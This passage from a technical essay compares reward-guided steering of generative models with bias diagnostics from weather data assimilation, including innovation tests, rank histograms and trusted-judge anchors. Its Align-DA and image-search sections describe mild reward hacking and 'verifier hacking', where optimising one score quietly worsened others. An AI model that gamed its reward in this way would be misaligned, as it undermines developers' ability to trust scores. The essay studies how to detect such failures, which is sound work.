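Some methods described as risk-averse do not address error in the reward. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) takes the reward as correct and steers a diffusion model to improve its worst outputs as well as its average. It measures risk by conditional value-at-risk, which here is minus the average reward of the worst outputs, for instance the worst 20 percent.

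When the method considers only the worst 20 percent of outputs, it finds a threshold score and treats all outputs above it as equally good. It multiplies any shortfall below the threshold by five. Existing samplers can use this adjusted reward without changes. In image generation with a reward for compressibility, the average score of the worst fifth improved from −89.7 to −78.4. With an aesthetic reward, it rose only from 5.52 to 5.53. In both cases, the same reward guided the sampler and scored the results.

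In the running example, the method's target has mean 2.20 and variance 0.14. Users want outputs near 1, but these score below the threshold, so the method treats them as bad outcomes. The share of outputs within 0.25 of the best one falls from 11 percent under ordinary tilting to about 1 in 7,000. The method therefore protects against bad outcomes only if the reward is right. To guard against reward error, a developer would have to consider the worst plausible reward for each output, as the pessimistic ensemble rules do, instead of the worst outputs under one reward.

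### What could anchor a reward?

Oceanographers sometimes directly compare a biased satellite's readings with those of a trusted instrument. *Variational bias correction of satellite oceanographic measurements incorporating observations of the bias* uses the differences as extra data for estimating the bias. The equivalent for a reward would be a set of outputs that both the reward model and a trusted judge have scored.

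In the running example, true quality is −(x − 1)²/2 and the reward is −(x − 4)²/2. True quality is −0.5 at both x = 0 and x = 2, while the reward is −8 at x = 0 and −2 at x = 2. The reward's error rises from −7.5 to −1.5 between these points, a slope of 3. Subtracting 3x from the reward moves its peak from 4 to 1, and tilting by the corrected reward gives N(0.5, 0.5), the same distribution that a correct reward would give. Two exact judgements of true quality are enough to find this correction because the error is linear in x.

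Human judgements are noisier. If each has a standard error of 2, 100 judged outputs from the base model determine the slope to within about 0.2, which is still accurate enough to be useful. As with HedgeTune, the judged outputs must also include the kind that steering selects. If the reward went wrong only above x = 2, about 2 of those 100 outputs would fall in that region, compared with half the outputs from N(2, 0.5). Similarly, Fowler and colleagues find that weather anchors usually help bias correction most late in the assimilation window, after the model's bias has built up. A developer should therefore have people judge steered outputs, and judge new ones after each correction, because the correction changes what the sampler produces.

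For mathematics and programming, the anchor can be a known answer or a set of software tests. These checks are precise but cover few tasks, and they are uninformative if the model never succeeds. In one of Afrin and Shihab's experiments, the model passed none of the programming tests, so every answer got the same score.

A second language model is a weaker anchor. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in a single anchor cannot be distinguished from an error shared by the whole ensemble. Two anchors with independent errors can separate the noise from the shared error, but independence is hard to ensure. When they compared two reward models from different families as anchors, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. With 80 pairs of answers, their guarantee on the size of the reward's error was too loose to be useful, and they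 estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000. Estimating a simple correction, such as the slope above, needs far fewer judgements but depends on choosing the right form for the error.

Human judges can also share a bias, such as a liking for confident answers, and collecting more judgements would not average it out. Fowler and colleagues expect biased anchor observations in weather prediction to do more harm the more weight they get. The same would apply to a large panel of people who all favour the same wrong answer.

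## How can one tell, while steering, that the reward is wrong?

Trusted judgements are scarce, so forecasters also check their assumptions with numbers that every assimilation cycle already produces. The most useful is the innovation, the difference between a reading and its forecast. If both are unbiased and their errors are independent, the innovation has mean zero and variance P + R, where P is the variance of the forecast error and R is the variance of the reading error. If innovations are usually larger than this variance implies, at least one assumption is wrong.

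### The size of the gap

In the running example, the innovation is 4 and P + R is 2, so its expected standard deviation is 1.41. The reward's peak lies 2.83 standard deviations from the forecast. If the assumptions were right, a gap at least this large would occur about once in 210 readings.

ECMWF runs this test on every variable it intends to assimilate. It treats an observation as suspect when the squared gap exceeds a set multiple of its expected value, and grades it on a four-level scale from correct to incorrect. The squared gap here is 16, eight times the expected value, so a threshold set at any multiple below eight would flag the reward.

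Forecasters can also test many readings together, using the minimum of the 4D-Var cost function. With one reading, twice this minimum equals the squared innovation divided by P + R, which should average 1. With p readings, it should average p. *Objective validation of data assimilation systems* (Desroziers, Berre and Chapnik, 2009) traces this criterion to Bennett and colleagues (1993) and Talagrand (1999). If the errors are Gaussian, twice the minimum follows a chi-squared distribution with standard deviation √(2p), which is about 45 for 1,000 readings. Assumed variances that are all 10 percent too small would raise the average from 1,000 to about 1,111, which is 2.5 standard deviations too high.

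The order of the innovations matters too, because successive innovations are uncorrelated when the gain is right. In the earlier example of a drifting truth, the thirtieth innovation is 1.55, which is unremarkable given an expected standard deviation of 1.02. But all thirty innovations are positive, and the chance of thirty independent innovations sharing a sign is about one in 500 million. A developer could look for the same pattern across unrelated prompts. If a reward favours longer answers than the base model's on all of them, either the reward is biased or the base model's answers are too short.

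### Separating forecast error from observation error

The innovation test checks only the sum of P and R, so it can miss an error in their ratio, which determines the gain. Suppose a forecaster assumes that both are 1, but P is really 0.2 and R is 1.8. The innovations have the expected variance of 2, so the test detects no problem. But the gain is 0.5 when it should be 0.1, and the update raises the expected squared error from 0.2 to 0.5.

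Understating both error variances by the same factor can leave the estimate accurate but make its intervals too narrow. In *A Review of Innovation-Based Methods to Jointly Estimate Model and Observation Error* (2018), Tandeo, Ailliot and colleagues simulated a one-variable system and set the assumed variances of both the model error and the observation error to a tenth of their true values. The average error stayed at its best value, 0.71, but the 95 percent intervals contained the truth only 36 percent of the time.

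To separate the two variances, forecasters also use the gap that remains after the update. Desroziers, Berre and colleagues (2005), in *Diagnosis of observation, background, and analysis error statistics in observation space*, showed that simple averages are enough if the system is linear and its gain is right:

average of (reading − analysis) × (reading − forecast) = R,

average of (analysis − forecast) × (reading − forecast) = P.

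These checks take almost no extra computation. A forecaster can also put the resulting estimates back into the system and repeat the calculation until the estimates converge.

With a single variable, repeating the calculation doesn't help, because it always returns the ratio of P to R that the forecaster started with. In the running example, the analysis is 2, so both products are 2 × 4 = 8. Setting both P and R to 8 makes the gap unsurprising, but the gain is still 0.5 and the mean is still 2.

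A network of instruments provides more information, because forecast errors often extend over hundreds of kilometres while many instruments err independently. In a 2009 paper, Desroziers and colleagues tested this on a simulated ring of observations, where the true standard deviations of the errors were 1 for the forecast and 2 for the observations. The repeated calculation started with these values reversed, at 2 and 1, and arrived at 1 and 1.9. But when the observation errors were correlated over 100 kilometres and the calculation treated them as independent, it settled at 1.6 and 1.5, which made the forecast look less accurate than the observations.

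A reward model probably resembles this second case. It tends to give similar outputs similar scores, and therefore similar errors, so its errors may vary as smoothly as the outputs' properties do. In *Observation errors*, a lecture for ECMWF's training course, Bormann (2026) advises forecasters to use several diagnostics because each depends on assumptions that may be false.

### Rank histograms

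A rank histogram tests the whole ensemble. A forecaster sorts the members from lowest to highest, finds where the observation falls among them, and counts the positions over many forecasts. With nine members there are ten positions, and in a reliable ensemble the observation should fall in each one 10 percent of the time. Too many observations at one end suggest a bias, too many at both ends suggest too little spread, and too many in the middle suggest too much spread.

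The forecaster has to allow for any observation errors, for example by adding noise of variance R to each member. In the running example, the reading of 4 would then lie above all nine members about 98 percent of the time. One such result is weak evidence of bias, since a perfect ensemble produces it a tenth of the time, but the same result in twenty independent cases would be strong evidence.

*Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) warns that the histograms' shapes are easy to misread. Too many observations at both ends can also come from a bias that changes with the situation, such as forecasts that are too warm on some days and too cold on others. An unreliable ensemble can even produce a flat histogram, for instance when a changing bias fills the ends and excessive spread on other days fills the middle. Cases close together in space or time are not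 independent, and neither are many prompts scored by one reward model.

### Rewards without a peak

A developer can compare the scores of steered outputs with those of the base model's outputs, since a preference model has no obvious reading to compare with a forecast. In the running example, steering at λ = 1 gives an average reward of −2.25, and 3 percent of the base model's outputs score at least that high. At λ = 4 the average is −0.42, and about 1 in 1,000 of the base model's outputs score at least that high.

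The rise in average reward score from the base model to the steered samples mostly reflects how strongly the sampler is steering. If the base model's scores are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, exact tilting with strength λ raises the average by λσ standard deviations, whether or not the reward is accurate. The rise is more useful for comparing prompts at a fixed λ, where an unusually large rise points to a prompt with widely spread or heavy-tailed scores. Someone can then read that prompt's outputs first.

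### A surprising reading or a rare request

Measuring the conflict perfectly still doesn't show which side is wrong. The table shows the innovation test for four combinations of reward and user, all with λ = 1. The last two columns give the expected squared distance from the output that users want.

| Reward's peak | Users want | Gap in standard deviations | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
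| 4 | 4 | 2.83 | 17.00 | 4.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.83 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 4 | −1 | 2.83 | 2.00 | 9.50 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.71 | 2.00 | 2.75 |

The test would flag the first three cases equally, although the reward in the first is exactly right. It would miss the fourth, where steering does harm.

Forecasters deal with this ambiguity by using what they know about how often instruments fail. *Generic QC Filters*, software documentation from the Joint Center for Satellite Data Assimilation, describes a check that starts with a prior probability of gross error. The check updates this probability based on the size of the innovation and, by default, rejects the observation if the updated probability exceeds 10 percent.

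Suppose gross errors are equally likely to produce any reading between −10 and 10. If 1 percent of readings contain such errors, the reading of 4 has a 9 percent chance of being one of them, and it passes the check. If 10 percent do, the chance rises to 52 percent, and the check rejects the reading. A weather centre can estimate the rate of gross errors from its records, but a developer needs judged outputs to learn how often a high score is false.

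The calculation also assumes that the forecast describes where the truth is likely to be, but a base model may not describe where the outputs users want are likely to be. If those outputs vary around the base model's mean with variance 16 instead of 1, a peak at 4 is an ordinary request. With the same failure rate, observing that peak slightly lowers the chance of a gross error, from 1 percent to 0.8 percent.

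### Evidence that the update did not use

A forecaster gets new observations within hours and can eventually compare the forecast with the actual weather. Evaluating a reward again on the same sample only repeats the old score, so new evidence about whether the reward is wrong has to come from another source.

The 2009 paper by Desroziers and colleagues describes a test that uses observations deliberately left out of the analysis. If the gain is right, the gap between such an observation and the analysis should be uncorrelated with the innovation. A negative correlation means that the update moves too far. In the earlier case that passed the innovation test (assumed variances of 1 and 1, true variances of 0.2 and 1.8), the average product of this gap and the innovation is −0.8 instead of 0.

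In steering, a trusted person could supply the missing observation. If that person prefers 1 in the running example, the gap to the steered mean is −1 and the innovation is 4, so their product is −4. A gain of 0.25 would bring the product to zero. The best gain is slightly higher, at 0.28, because a stronger reward also narrows the spread of outputs. One prompt gives only one product, so a developer would average over many unrelated prompts.

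### Align-DA

One can also check the reward against later outcomes. *Align-DA* (Sun, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used such outcomes to improve a diffusion model that generates possible states of the global atmosphere. The model starts from a forecast made two days earlier, and guidance can steer its samples towards new observations. The rewards are applied through retraining rather than during generation, but the training objective has the same tilted target as steering.

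For weather from 2018, they generated 32 candidate states per case and scored each in three ways:

- its error compared with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by ECMWF;
- the error of a 48-hour forecast started from it, which they made with an AI weather model called FengWu and compared with ERA5 two days later;
- how closely its winds matched ERA5 in their balance between pressure differences and the Earth's rotation.

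They then trained the model on 4,000 pairs to prefer candidates in the top tenth on all three scores to candidates in the bottom tenth. A second version used only the wind-balance score. The table gives mean squared errors for 2019. "With observations" means that diffusion posterior sampling was used to add simulated readings at 1 percent of the grid.

| Test | Original model | Wind balance only | All three rewards |
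|---|---|---|---|
| State, no observations | 0.0643 | 0.0645 | 0.0611 |
| State, with observations | 0.0609 | 0.0612 | 0.0593 |
| 48-hour forecast, no observations | 0.1146 | 0.1151 | 0.1080 |
| 48-hour forecast, with observations | 0.0969 | 0.0972 | 0.0943 |

Training on wind balance alone raised the balance score from 93.85 to 95.00, while training on all three rewards raised it only to 94.19. But the model trained on balance alone had slightly larger errors than the original model in every row of the table. This is a mild case of reward hacking, and someone checking only the balance score would have missed it. Sun and colleagues call the loss of accuracy statistically insignificant, but the error of the state without observations rose by about 0.3 percent, and they measured random variation of only 0.045 percent between sampling runs.

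Judging by the later forecast also reversed the ranking of the retrained model and 3D-Var, a traditional method that fits a forecast and observations at a single time. 3D-Var produced a more accurate state than the retrained model (0.0581 compared with 0.0593) but a less accurate 48-hour forecast (0.0952 compared with 0.0943).

The outcomes were not fully independent of the training. FengWu produced the starting forecasts, the forecast reward and the final forecast test, so the model may have learned to suit FengWu in particular. ERA5 also served as the truth in both training and testing. In another test with real observations, retraining cut the error from 0.0634 to 0.0610, but Sun and colleagues had first removed readings that differed noticeably from ERA5. A stricter test would use a different forecasting model and check its forecasts against instruments that ERA5 doesn't use.

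### What a steered system could log

Few steered outputs can be checked against an outcome as clear as tomorrow's weather, but a developer can still record three kinds of evidence that the sampler doesn't use.

Changes in features the reward doesn't score are the easiest to record. In the running example, steering moves the second property's average from 0 to 1.6, a shift that would be about ten standard errors from zero in a sample of 25 outputs. In the training experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, such measurements revealed that a length penalty had made the model state more confidence. But a shift isn't necessarily harmful, since users may want both properties to rise.

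A second rater can estimate quality if it plays no part in choosing the outputs. In the earlier example, where quality and error had equal variance, the best of 100 outputs scored 3.5 above average but was only 1.8 better in quality. A second rater with equally large but independent errors would give it about 1.8 on average. If the two raters' errors had a correlation of 0.9, however, the second score would be about 3.4 and would reveal little of the overrating.

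*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) searched for images that scored high with one automatic rater, then checked them with others. Searching for a high aesthetic score lowered the score for matching the prompt, and searching for a high prompt-matching score lowered the aesthetic score. The paper calls this verifier hacking. Yet a language model that graded the images overall could still give higher grades to the results of either search. A fall in a second rater's score is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the outputs have become worse.

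On a general set of prompts, every score improved when the search used either ImageReward, which imitates human preferences, or a combination of all three raters. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) also combines these three raters, by choosing the image with the best average rank. A rater in the combination can no longer serve as an independent check, because the search favours images that that rater overrates.

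The most direct evidence comes from having people compare steered and unsteered outputs without knowing which is which. In the running example, a judge who always picks the output closer to 1 would choose the steered one about 53 percent of the time at λ = 1 and 14 percent at λ = 4. Twenty comparisons would usually be enough to show that the judge prefers unsteered outputs at λ = 4, but distinguishing 53 percent from an even split takes more than 1,000.

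Many tests of steering have used substitutes for human judges, such as the larger reward model used by Khalaf and colleagues or the known answers used by Gui and colleagues. *Tuning Real-World Image Restoration at Inference* (2026), which steers a model that repairs damaged images, includes a user study as well as automatic scores. A study of finished images can show whether a method worked on them, but to catch a reward that fails on new requests, a developer would have to keep collecting human judgements while the system is in use.
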